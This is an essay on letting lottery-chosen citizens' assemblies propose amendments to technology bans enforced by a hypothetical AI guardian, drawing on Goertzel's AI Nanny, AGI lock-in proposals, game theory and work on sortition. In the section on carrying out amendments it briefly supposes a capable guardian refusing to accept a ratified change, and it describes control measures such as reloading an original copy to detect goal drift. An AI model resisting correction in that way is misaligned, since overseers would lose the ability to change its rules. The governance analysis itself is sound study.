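# Citizens' assemblies as proposers of amendments to AI-enforced technology limits

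## What an AI-enforced technology limit is, and what amending one would involve

An AI-enforced technology limit is a rule that forbids or restricts a technology and is enforced by an advanced AI rather than by police or inspectors. No AI has ever held this power. The idea comes from writers on catastrophic risk, who worry that synthetic biology, nanotechnology or AI itself could one day let a handful of people do enormous damage faster than governments could notice and stop them. A few of these writers have asked whether an AI could detect and stop such people.

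An AI guardian is an AI that enforces limits on technology, and its mandate is the set of rules it enforces and the powers it has to enforce them. A mandate that seemed sensible in one decade would presumably look wrong in places a few decades later, because some feared technology had turned out to be harmless or one thought harmless had turned out to be dangerous. An amendment is a change to the mandate that tightens, loosens, adds or removes a technology limit. Amending takes at least two powers, which different bodies can hold. The power of proposal is the right to put a specific amendment before whoever decides on it. Ratification is the decision itself, made for example by popular vote or by states. The power of proposal could go to a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, usually 50 to 200, who are chosen by lottery to hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations.

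No AI guardian exists to observe, so any claim about amending its rules relies on analogy, either with human constitutions or with citizens' assemblies that met on other subjects.

### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early and unusually concrete description of a guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). Goertzel wanted to delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly improves itself and the future becomes radically uncertain, until people had worked out how to make it go well. The argument has five premises: halting technological progress is not practical; progress lets individuals and small groups do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources; people will get worse at monitoring all this; an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of launching a good Singularity; and a permanent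 or very long constraint on new technology would be undesirable. Goertzel marks the last premise as a value judgement. It explains the metaphor, since a nanny leaves once the children have grown up.

The AI Goertzel describes would be somewhat smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide, control a massive force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. It would act on an explicit list of preprogrammed goals, with strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary, it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. In the meantime it should help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

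Goertzel's list includes a mandate to prevent the development of any technology that would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals. The list doesn't name the banned technologies, so the Nanny decides what to ban. A person who thought a particular ban was mistaken would have no specific provision to remove and would have to persuade the Nanny that it had misjudged the threat.

Two items on the list come close to letting people make revisions. One is a strong inhibition against doing anything whose outcome "a strong majority of humans would oppose" had they heard of the plan beforehand. The Nanny estimates how people would react rather than holding a vote, and Goertzel leaves open how large a strong majority is. The inhibition might keep the Nanny from shutting a popular laboratory, but it gives nobody a way to write a new limit or replace a clumsy one. The other item is a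 mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that the Nanny may be misinterpreting its original goals. This could help correct a misreading of good goals, but it offers no way to change bad goals. The Nanny also decides who counts as thoughtful and whether they have a point. Neither item gives anyone a right to propose an amendment or lets a vote bind the Nanny to accept one.

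Goertzel's essay imagines a critic who asks what happens if people realise they made a mistake in the goals and want to tweak them. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution and points to the open-mindedness mandate, but concedes that the Nanny might misinterpret that too. Another critic supposes that somebody spots a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny starts up, when it is too late to undo anything. Goertzel replies only "Oops." Goertzel also considers what would happen if researchers learned how to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years. The world would still have to wait out the other 180, and Goertzel recommends patience. This is a clear case for an amendment, because the restriction would remain in force after the reason for it had gone.

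Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a different objection, recorded by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963 in the LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI*. They suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most if not all of the problems of programming a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that keeps humane goals even as it becomes vastly more capable. If they are right, the Nanny is no shortcut, and Goertzel's case for building one first is much weaker. Goertzel finds this general line of objection implausible because he thinks keeping goals fixed in a machine that keeps rewriting itself is a much harder problem than building a safe Nanny.

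### Constitutions that could last indefinitely

Goertzel meant the Nanny to be temporary. Twelve years later, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution of this general kind could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if its founders wanted it to. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an AGI-based institution could hold on to goals such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is in effect a technology limit.

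Founders could preserve a goal as an entire digital mind that has spent a long time learning what they meant and can judge cases they never thought of. Such a mind would hold far more information about the goal than a written text does. Copying protects the mind because, if random damage strikes each copy independently, the chance that it corrupts a majority of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Similar redundancy also protects computation. Performing *w* operations with error correction takes a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which stays manageable even for huge *w*.

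Keeping an AI's goals stable is harder than storing information. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. To guard against this, an institution could keep an untouched copy of the original system and start it up fresh to judge any hard case. It could also reset its working systems often to a tested state, and have copies with less exposure to the world supervise copies with more. Outsiders would pose little threat to an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance and more loyal AI systems than there are people to watch. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the claims about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure about alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goal its makers intend) and about preventing its goals from drifting. They argue only about what is feasible, and leave open whether anyone would do it.

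*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) outlines how a constitution could be fixed in place after AGI arrives, in a scenario where a single power or alliance dominates the world and wants to do so.

1. It aligns an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means to enforce, either by letting it run the country outright or by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputes.
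3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what the system has learned, in several locations.
4. It reloads the original AGI to check that later systems, which have gone on learning, still adhere to their original goals.

In a shorter version of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill compares the reloading step to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, decide what the American constitution means. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's AI systems were aligned. A worldwide limit on some technology might plausibly begin that way, without a world government.

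A human constitution has a formal amendment procedure, but it can also change informally. Judges read old words in new ways, officials die and their successors care about other things, soldiers refuse to put down a revolt, or a richer and happier country next door makes the ruling party lose faith in itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman review the historical causes of instability and find that an AGI-run institution could escape most of them, at least if it faced no rival power outside. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that ageing mattered less than people suppose, since abolishing it would have kept the average dictator in office only about four years longer. A guardian would keep enforcing a foolish clause that in a human constitution would often fall into disuse, so the formal procedure would be the only way to remove it.

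Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. They also point out that an institution able to prevent every revolution could still let the population change the system by voting. An endorsed source of change is in effect an amendment rule, but the founders would have to include it early. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. The chance to add a fair amendment rule could therefore pass well before anything looked permanent.

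The danger with an AI guardian that enforces a technology limit is that nobody could change the limit. The documents that AI companies now call constitutions are a poor guide here because they have the opposite weakness. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on the text that the AI company Anthropic wrote to shape its Claude models, objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the text and could rewrite it at any time.

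### Five steps, with an invented example

Suppose a guardian AI's mandate bans all laboratory work that changes which animals a respiratory virus can infect. Fifteen years later, vaccine researchers want the ban narrowed so that they can work, in a dozen sealed facilities, on strains that cannot reproduce outside a laboratory culture. Under human law, they could lobby, or test the edge of the rule and see whether they were prosecuted. Under Goertzel's Nanny, they could only ask the AI to change the rule. If the mandate has an amendment rule, their request has to pass through five steps.

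The first step in amending the ban is setting the agenda, which means deciding to reconsider the ban at all. The trigger might be a petition with enough signatures or an automatic review every ten years. A body that controls the agenda can keep the ban in place without refuting the researchers, by never taking up their arguments.

The next step is to draft the new text, which might exempt certain strains or laboratories, or replace the ban with licences. Whoever drafts it holds the power of proposal, because they decide which of the possible changes people get to vote on. A public that would have accepted the twelve sealed laboratories may see only a proposal for outright repeal, and reject it. The wording also has to settle more cases than it does in ordinary law, because a guardian needs a settled answer where a human inspector would use common sense, such as when a strain reproduces very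 slightly outside its culture. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an AGI working through such edge cases with the people it serves before it has to rule on one.

Technical reviewers check whether the draft would do what its drafters intend and what it would risk, such as a crippled strain recovering or someone passing off forbidden work as permitted work. Human institutions do this kind of checking tolerably well when the gap in expertise is modest. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of central banks, where legislators with economists on their staff can tell whether the bank is hitting its inflation target and can replace its leadership if it isn't. But a guardian might well be the best virologist in the world, and then the reviewers would be relying on the judgement of the system whose rules they were reviewing.

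Ratification is the decision to adopt or reject the draft. Voters or governments might make it, and adoption might require a supermajority, a set share of the vote above one half. People can use amendments to win freedoms back from the guardian, but also to give it more power. Rost describes how legislatures that watched a superintelligent authority do well in its first domain might rationally hand it one domain after another, with proper democratic authorisation each time, until the levels of government below it had little left to decide. In the virus case, the next amendment could extend the ban to bacteria as easily as loosen it.

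Finally, the AI has to carry out the change, a step with no real counterpart in human law. Goertzel's Nanny has a strong inhibition against modifying its goals. MacAskill's reloaded original would compare the working guardian with the founding constitution, and a guardian that had stopped enforcing part of the virus ban because of an amendment would look exactly like one that had drifted. Writing the founding goal differently avoids this problem. An amendment conflicts with the goal "enforce the virus ban", but if the goal is "enforce whatever the mandate contains after any valid amendment", narrowing the ban leaves the goal unchanged, and the reloaded original only has to check whether the ratification was valid. A very capable AI might still not comply, and our vaccine researchers would find out when they ordered the first strain. Rost treats corrigibility, the property of accepting correction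 despite incentives to resist it, as an open problem in any system capable enough to resist.

### Where a citizens' assembly would come in

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lottery. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes the aim as a small working model of the whole population, in which every person has a roughly equal chance of a seat. Groups chosen this way are called mini-publics, and a citizens' assembly is one kind. A plain lottery can produce an unrepresentative group, by chance or because some kinds of people are more likely to decline the invitation. Organisers therefore use stratified selection, a lottery adjusted to match the population on chosen traits. If a fifth of adults are over 65, about 20 of 100 seats go to that age group. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) mentions matching on nationality, ethnic origin, gender and social class; age,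 region and education are also common.

The members then learn about the issue, hear from witnesses, deliberate and vote. An assembly on the invented virus ban would start with the basics of how such research works and what the ban covers. It would then hear from people with a stake or a view, including the vaccine researchers and probably also biosafety specialists and someone who lives next door to one of the twelve laboratories. The members would then debate among themselves and vote on a text. Many organisers look for more than a bare majority. DemocracyNext, in *AI governance*, speaks of finding common ground that a supermajority can support.

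*Artificial intelligence and democracy* refers to an OECD report that documented hundreds of citizens' assemblies or similar bodies, including Ireland's, which considered changes to the national constitution. *Living constitutions* (2026), a paper on public participation in writing rules for AI models, uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation to distinguish consulting people from giving them a share of control. On this view, asking for input with no obligation to act on it can be legitimate, as long as nobody mistakes it for binding authority. An assembly that may only recommend a narrower virus ban is being consulted, while one whose text has to go to ratification holds the power of proposal. A permanent body proposed in Belgium would be roughly of the second type, since it could decide whether a measure goes to a referendum.

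As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a full design in which an assembly chosen by lot proposes amendments to limits that an AI enforces, though the parts exist separately. Rost specifies a superintelligent authority that has a bounded domain, that humans can suspend or dissolve, and that must be reauthorised periodically. Rost does so only to evaluate the concept, and notes that no established literature addresses it directly. In *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues want a governance council and an ethics council to oversee AGI, with wide public participation around them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* sketches parallel citizens' juries to oversee AGI. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* recounts that Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang have called for a global citizens' assembly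 on AI.

The closest detailed scheme is American and much more modest. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who, after a three-month briefing, would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. Later councils could keep, amend or replace those three. Companies, research organisations and public petitions with at least 100,000 signatures would supply the candidate texts. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would analyse them and could reconvene the council if AI capabilities outpaced the rules. For the initial choice, citizens would therefore have something close to a power of ratification, while others did the drafting. The stakes are also lower, because an AI company that disliked all three constitutions could train its models on another one and give up its federal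 contracts.

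## The case for letting randomly chosen citizens propose amendments

Members of Frazier's council would choose among constitutions written by other people, whereas a citizens' assembly with the power of proposal would write the text itself. The case for giving an assembly that power under an AI guardian has to rest on analogy, drawing on arguments for citizens' assemblies that would help govern today's AI or look after future generations. Those arguments concern the members' interests, the fairness of a lottery, people's claim to help write the rules that bind them, and trust between rivals.

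### Members with no office to keep

If a legislature could propose amendments to the invented ban on virus research, a senator whose state is home to a vaccine company might want the exemption to cover that company's laboratories. Another senator, up for election a month after a laboratory accident made the news, might want no exemption at all. If the companies held the power to propose, they would write the exemption around their own products, and a government would write it partly in response to what a rival's laboratories might do. None of them has to be malicious to do this, because each stands to gain or lose from the wording for reasons unrelated to whether the research is safe.

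Choosing members by lottery removes electoral incentives. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, says of assembly members on the podcast Denizen that "they're not thinking about their reelection because they can't be reelected." They also don't need campaign money, which removes much of lobbyists' usual leverage. The philosopher Tyler John writes in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* that political leaders rarely plan more than two to five years ahead, partly because voters reward visible results before the next election. That horizon is too short for technology limits, since a ban's harms and benefits may take decades to appear.

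Companies have a different conflict of interest. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has said he would rather have the current AI companies set reasonable boundaries themselves. In Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Rich Wilson, who works on citizens' assemblies, reply that this leaves too much power with people who must weigh profit against humanity's welfare. They point out that OpenAI's founders saw this problem and so put a profit-making company under a board with a duty to humanity. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had proposed that a citizens' assembly selected from around the world replace the appointed board members or sit alongside them.

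Governments may not correct for the companies' interests. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that financial and political incentives in the United States both push the people in charge towards acceleration. An assembly would at least include people whose careers don't depend on what they propose.

The argument covers only the interests that come with a job in politics or industry. A nurse chosen by lottery may own shares in a vaccine company or hope to work for one afterwards. A defender can reply that a hundred strangers have differing private interests, while legislators share the wish to be re-elected. That seems right about ordinary shareholdings, but it is less reassuring if a lobbyist learns the members' names. As precautions, John proposes a large assembly of roughly 100 to 600 people, salaries in line with those of national legislators, and a single term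 of three to five years. The pay makes members harder to bribe, and the short term gives interest groups less time to reach them.

### Paying members for how the future turned out

John takes seriously the problem that members who cannot be re-elected also cannot be voted out for doing the job badly. A futures assembly, a citizens' assembly tasked with representing future generations, might do well with only clear instructions. In a Japanese study John cites, parents who cast a vote on behalf of their children chose a different party from their usual one in a sizeable minority of cases. But members could still be impatient, weak-willed or corrupt, so John proposes paying them later according to how well they served the future.

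In the simplest version, auditors look back after 30 years and set each former member's pension bonus. This gives members a financial reason to care about the next 30 years, but not about anything later. John therefore has each assembly audit the one that sat 30 years before it, and its own bonus depends partly on how fairly it does so. Members in 2030 would then have to satisfy the auditors of 2060, who would in turn be judged by the auditors of 2090. Chaining the audits could in principle extend how far ahead members have reason to look, though John doubts that it would reach beyond a thousand years or so.

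A series of audits could fail at the last one, because the final auditors answer to nobody. John gives two ways around this. The members could all know that the final auditors, like jurors, will judge fairly without being paid to. Or the scheme could have no known end, so that every assembly expects another to follow.

The economist Charlotte Siegmann worked out, in an appendix to John's paper, when the open-ended version holds together. The main condition is

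γ < 1 − δ

Here γ is the pleasure an auditor gets from giving away one pound, measured in pounds of the auditor's own money. δ is the share of a future bonus's value that members lose to impatience, the chance of dying before payday and the chance that the government abolishes the scheme. If a pound due in 30 years is worth 25p to a member today, δ is 0.75, and the scheme works only if giving away a pound pleases the auditor less than receiving 25p would. More generous auditors will hand out bonuses whatever their predecessors did, so the threat of withholding them is not credible.

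Even when the condition holds, both good and bad outcomes are mathematically possible. In a line of corrupt assemblies, each could reward its predecessor for nothing and expect the same from its successor. John thinks this is unlikely because people tend to follow the norms of an office, organisers would explain only the honest version to new members, and the public would demand the repeal of an openly corrupt assembly.

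Decisions about technology limits would be hard to audit. If an assembly loosened the virus ban on thin evidence and no disaster followed, auditors who judged by results would pay a bonus for a reckless gamble. If the assembly kept the ban, nobody could count the vaccines that researchers never made, so excessive caution would look harmless. And if loosening the ban caused a global catastrophe, there might be no auditors left. Auditors could avoid rewarding lucky gambles by judging members on what they could have known at the time, but they would then have to reconstruct the state of virology 30 years earlier. John doesn't choose between the two standards, and would hire archivists to keep the necessary records. John admits that nobody has tried anything like the scheme.

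### An equal chance of a seat

Elections give people equal votes but very unequal chances of winning office. A candidate needs money, a party and usually a name that people recognise. In a lottery everyone has the same chance, regardless of wealth or fame. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a manifesto from One Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for economic democracy, quotes Montesquieu's view that choosing by lot belongs to democracy and choosing by election to aristocracy.

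The argument for a lottery applies better to proposing amendments than to ratifying them. Everyone can have an equal vote on whether to ratify an amendment, but eight billion people can't draft one together, so a small group has to. Choosing that group by merit, wealth or popularity implies that most people have a weaker claim than others to write the rules, while choosing it by lottery does not. DemocracyNext makes the related point that sortition rotates responsibility, since nobody can take part in every decision.

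If organisers filled 200 seats at random from a world of about eight billion people, counting children, each person would have a one in 40 million chance of being chosen. A fresh draw every year for 60 years would raise that to about one in 670,000. Hardly anybody would ever serve, so the equality lies in how the world treats people's claims and has little to do with taking part.

Stratified selection can also give people who accept an invitation unequal chances of a seat. Suppose two groups of equal size each get half the seats, but one in five people invited from the first group accepts, compared with one in ten from the second. Everyone has the same chance of a seat before the replies come in, but among those who accept, a member of the second group is twice as likely to get one. Defenders can accept this because the alternative is an assembly with too many members from the first group.

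People who aren't selected for an assembly could still help set its agenda. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, described how assemblies could run in parallel with online agenda-setting through Polis, software that finds points of agreement in large numbers of opinions. Tang credited vTaiwan, a consultation process that used Polis, with half a dozen laws and regulations, including rules for Uber. An assembly on technology limits could use something similar to learn which limits people most wanted to reopen.

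### A rule for everyone, with authors from everywhere

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) complained that politicians and scientists discussing a new AI agency that year had not mentioned the billions of people the technology would affect, and asked whether those people also deserved a say in decisions about it. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) discussed why officials, experts and companies should not settle AI's purpose and limits by themselves.

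The argument is stronger when an AI guardian enforces the rule. People who dislike an ordinary law can often move abroad, but no one could escape a worldwide technology limit by moving. If being bound by a rule gives people some claim to a say in it, everyone on Earth has that claim, and no existing legislature represents them all.

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that a worldwide referendum would satisfy the claim. The defenders must also show that a yes-or-no vote comes too late, after the drafters have chosen the options. People with different lives would presumably think of different options. Landemore also holds that a group with a wider range of minds catches mistakes that a narrower group misses, which is a claim about competence more than about rights.

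There is some evidence that the public and the people now deciding want different things. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, while the Trump administration had rejected a slowdown. The pollsters worded the question differently and asked only Americans. People in a poorer country might well want some technologies sooner, which would be a reason to include them in an assembly too.

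Under the 2023 plan, a single global assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and on a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies would write policies for their own countries. The United Nations would commission the process. Separate groups, including leaders in AI, would design and run it, and members of earlier assemblies would join its governing body. Landemore's August 2026 essay for Noema sets out a more detailed plan in three tiers, because she now worries that there may be no time for a proper global assembly first.

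The first tier is a consultation run by AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta already reach around a billion people each, and their models could ask users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Landemore expects a short interim draft within months. The organisers could report results by region, so that a Western emphasis on privacy would not hide Indian or African respondents' stronger interest in development and control over data. Landemore cites a precedent in which Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a week.

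In the second tier, people talk to each other online with AI facilitators, as participants in Meta's community forums have done on a smaller scale. They test the interim draft and replace parts of it. In the slower third tier, local and national assemblies meet in every country and region, with referendums where possible, and pass their results to a concluding global assembly. That assembly can ratify, amend or supersede the earlier drafts. If time runs out before the process finishes, the interim draft is still available.

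Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because the users of a few AI products may not represent humanity and the models that summarise their answers have biases of their own. She defends it by noting that men wrote most early democratic constitutions and left women out, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without throwing the constitutions away. This defence is reasonable for a document that governments merely cite, but it is a dangerous precedent for a guardian's mandate, because later generations could correct those constitutions only by amending or reinterpreting them. If engineers gave the interim draft to a guardian without an amendment rule, the people whom the first tier had missed might never get a say in it.

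One Project wants the global body to be permanent and its decisions binding. Its proposed Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would decide what AI should serve and which risks are unacceptable. A technical body would turn those goals and limits into enforceable standards and answer to the assemblies for the result. States would do most of the enforcement, for instance through existing regulation or control over the supply of advanced chips.

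One Project cites past assemblies as evidence, but not always carefully. It writes that France's climate convention produced binding recommendations, whereas Democracy Without Borders says only that the convention influenced a climate bill. One Project also reports a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules", but respondents could support that and still want someone else to make the final decision.

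Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign backed by the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, is pursuing part of this programme in diplomacy. It wants international AI governance to include community assemblies and global deliberation. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum for all member states. A place in that dialogue would let citizens be heard, but it would not give them the right to put a text to a vote.

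### A witness that rivals could trust

The newest argument comes from *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the companies building the most advanced AI needed to slow down, and Elon Musk agreed. Landemore and Tang doubt that this is enough, because no company wants to slow down alone, and neither does the United States or China. The race between companies is connected to the race between countries, because American companies and officials use competition with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

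Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt, though people often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. All of them would rather have the stag, and they take the hare only when they stop trusting each other.

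Landemore and Tang rank the outcomes without giving numbers, so the payoffs in the table below are invented to match their ranking. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A should slow down if it is sure that B will, since 4 is better than 3, and race if it is sure that B will race, since 2 is better than 0. Both countries slowing down and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one they end up in depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. So A slows down only if *p* is greater than two thirds.

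Two small changes show how fragile this is. If A fears military defeat, so that being left behind is worth −4 instead of 0, the confidence it needs rises from two thirds to six sevenths. If A instead has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the hunt, then with the original payoffs A has to be about 92% sure of each.

In theory, players in a stag hunt will cooperate without being forced if they are assured that the others will too. For Landemore and Tang, that assurance means verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a step towards verification by promising outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But the companies would engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which gives a rival company little reason to be reassured and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang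 propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

The assembly would be useful because it is independent. Bus drivers and teachers from 60 countries can't inspect a data centre, so technical evaluators would still have to do the verifying. The assembly might decide what counts as going too fast and say publicly whether the evaluators' findings show that someone did. Chinese and American officials might find such a statement harder to dismiss from a body that included their own citizens than from each other's governments. This is a conjecture, as no government has yet been in that position.

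The argument also depends on whether the players have stag-hunt preferences. President Trump, in remarks that Hendrix reports, rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins." Someone who believes this would rather race ahead alone than slow down together. If the 3 in the table is changed to a 5 to reflect that preference, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which A should race even when it is certain that B will slow down. A credible witness can't help there, because A isn't racing out of distrust. Landemore and Tang would answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it, and that leaders who understood this would not want it. That may be right, but then leaders would have to be persuaded of it before any assembly could help.

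One Project relies on compulsion, with binding rules for every company and enforcement by the democratic states that control the chip supply, whether or not China joins. An AI guardian would be the extreme version of that approach. No country could break a limit unnoticed, so governments would no longer share the stag hunters' worry that others will defect. But a government that had accepted the guardian would have to fear that a rival will get the virus ban rewritten to suit its own laboratories. Refusing the guardian and keeping one's own weapons programme would then be the safe choice, like hunting hare alone. If Washington or Beijing drafted the amendments, the other would read every proposal as a move in the race. A drafting body that no government controls could make cooperation look safer, and this may be the best reason to let an assembly propose amendments rather than only comment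 on them.

### From these designs to a guardian's mandate

None of these proposals gives an assembly quite the power it would need under a guardian. Some give it too little, and others let it both propose and ratify changes.

| Proposal | Does the body advise, propose or decide? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly for OpenAI's board, as Democracy Without Borders describes it | It decides, alone or with appointed members, but for one company | It would need authority over the guardian whoever built it, and a procedure for sending amendments to an outside vote |
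| Global and local assemblies of Landemore and colleagues | The global body proposes boundaries; nobody is obliged to vote on them | Someone would have to guarantee a ratification vote and bind the guardian to the result |
| Three-tier plan in Noema | The last assembly decides on the text, but the text binds nobody in law | The assembly would have to meet again when technology changed, and write rules precise enough to enforce |
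| GAIA, from One Project | The assemblies decide on goals and red lines; experts implement them | The assemblies would send new red lines to ratification, and the guardian would enforce those that passed |
| Futures assembly in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* | It mostly advises | It would need the right to force a vote, before a body able to amend the mandate |

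The three-tier plan would change the most in character. Landemore compares its result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over the decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. Vague phrases are acceptable in such a document, but not in a guardian's mandate. A state that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips.

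John's design needs the smallest addition. In a footnote on stronger powers that a futures assembly might one day have, John includes the right to put legislation directly before a legislature and force a vote, which is almost exactly the power to propose amendments. In the case of the virus ban, the members would spend their first year on learning and on auditing an earlier assembly. They could then send an exemption for the twelve laboratories to ratification, and no government or company could stop the vote.

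John also has a rule for changing the assembly's own procedures, such as the way it scores its predecessors. Two successive assemblies must approve the change by a supermajority, and it takes effect only when a third takes office. With terms of three to five years, that would be three to ten years after the first vote. Founders could borrow the rule for amendments that loosen the most dangerous limits, so that no single assembly could loosen them in a moment of enthusiasm. The rule would be too slow for an urgent new ban.

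John is wary of giving the assembly stronger powers too soon, because governments have tended to abolish institutions for future generations that had too much formal power. A guardian could protect the assembly from abolition if the founders included this in the mandate. Members would then have more reason to trust that their bonuses would arrive, which lowers δ in Siegmann's condition. But a legislature could no longer repeal the assembly, and the threat of repeal is one of John's main safeguards against successive assemblies rewarding each other for nothing.

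## The case for confining citizens to advice, or placing the power elsewhere

Many people who admire citizens' assemblies would not let one force a vote on a guardian's mandate, let alone shield it from repeal. Some would have citizens state their values and leave the drafting to specialists. Others think the power belongs to the whole citizenry, to experts or to states. Their arguments are about ordinary democracies or the regulation of today's AI, so they apply to a guardian only by analogy.

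### Citizens set the aims, specialists write the text

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance. An assembly is well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because this is a question about shared purposes and members have time to consider it. It is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge. An emergency also needs a fast response, but the public has a claim to decide what officials may do in its name, so Xiyue would have an assembly help set the limits of emergency action beforehand and leave officials free to act within them. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether the institutions had acted legitimately.

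Applied to the invented ban on virus research, with its exemption for twelve laboratories, the division might look like this.

| Task | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State values and tolerable risk | Assembly | Decide how large a chance of an accident is worth accepting for better vaccines |
| Diagnose an incident | Specialists | Find out how a strain escaped from one laboratory |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within bounds an assembly helped to set | Close all twelve laboratories for up to 90 days |
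| Review conduct | Assembly | Judge whether closing the other eleven was justified |

In one respect this would suit a guardian even better than it suits a government. A guardian might act within seconds, so people could influence what it did in an emergency only through rules written beforehand. Assembly members also wouldn't need expertise in virology.

But drafting an amendment isn't one of the four tasks. It is slow work, which suits an assembly, and technical work, which suits specialists. The natural extension of Xiyue's scheme is for the assembly to state a tolerable risk and for specialists to turn that into a text. Suppose the assembly says it will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious escape. The drafters could apply that ceiling to all twelve laboratories together, in which case the chance of at least one escape over 30 years is at most about 0.3%. Or they could apply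 it to each laboratory separately, and then the chance could be as high as

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰ ≈ 3.5%

because twelve laboratories over 30 years make 360 laboratory-years. Both texts respect what the assembly said, and a specialist who wanted the research to go ahead would know which one to write. In effect, much of the power of proposal would stay with the drafters.

Xiyue's own example suggests that citizens could do more. The post cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as evidence that assemblies can apply values to collective objectives, and the convention did so by turning a long-term emissions target into concrete policy proposals. An assembly that can do that can presumably write an amendment with specialists' help. A defender of the division might settle for letting specialists draft the text and requiring the assembly to approve it before ratification. Members could then send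 back the version with the looser ceiling, provided somebody had pointed out the difference to them. This sensible compromise would give citizens a veto over proposals, which is well beyond advice.

### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, would object to letting an assembly make binding decisions even if its members drafted very well. She makes the case in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) gives a shorter version, and *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) clarifies the key term, "blind deference". Her argument runs roughly as follows.

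1. People govern themselves only if they have a real opportunity to shape the laws that bind them and to endorse those laws as their own.
2. Deference is blind when the person deferring has no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information.
3. People disagree about values, so a representative sample of them disagrees too. On a contested question, the sample's majority will share some outsiders' values and oppose others'.
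4. An outsider who knows only that the majority backed a measure has no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority, who heard the same evidence and deliberated just as long.
5. Requiring everyone to accept the majority's verdict therefore requires blind deference, which is incompatible with self-government.

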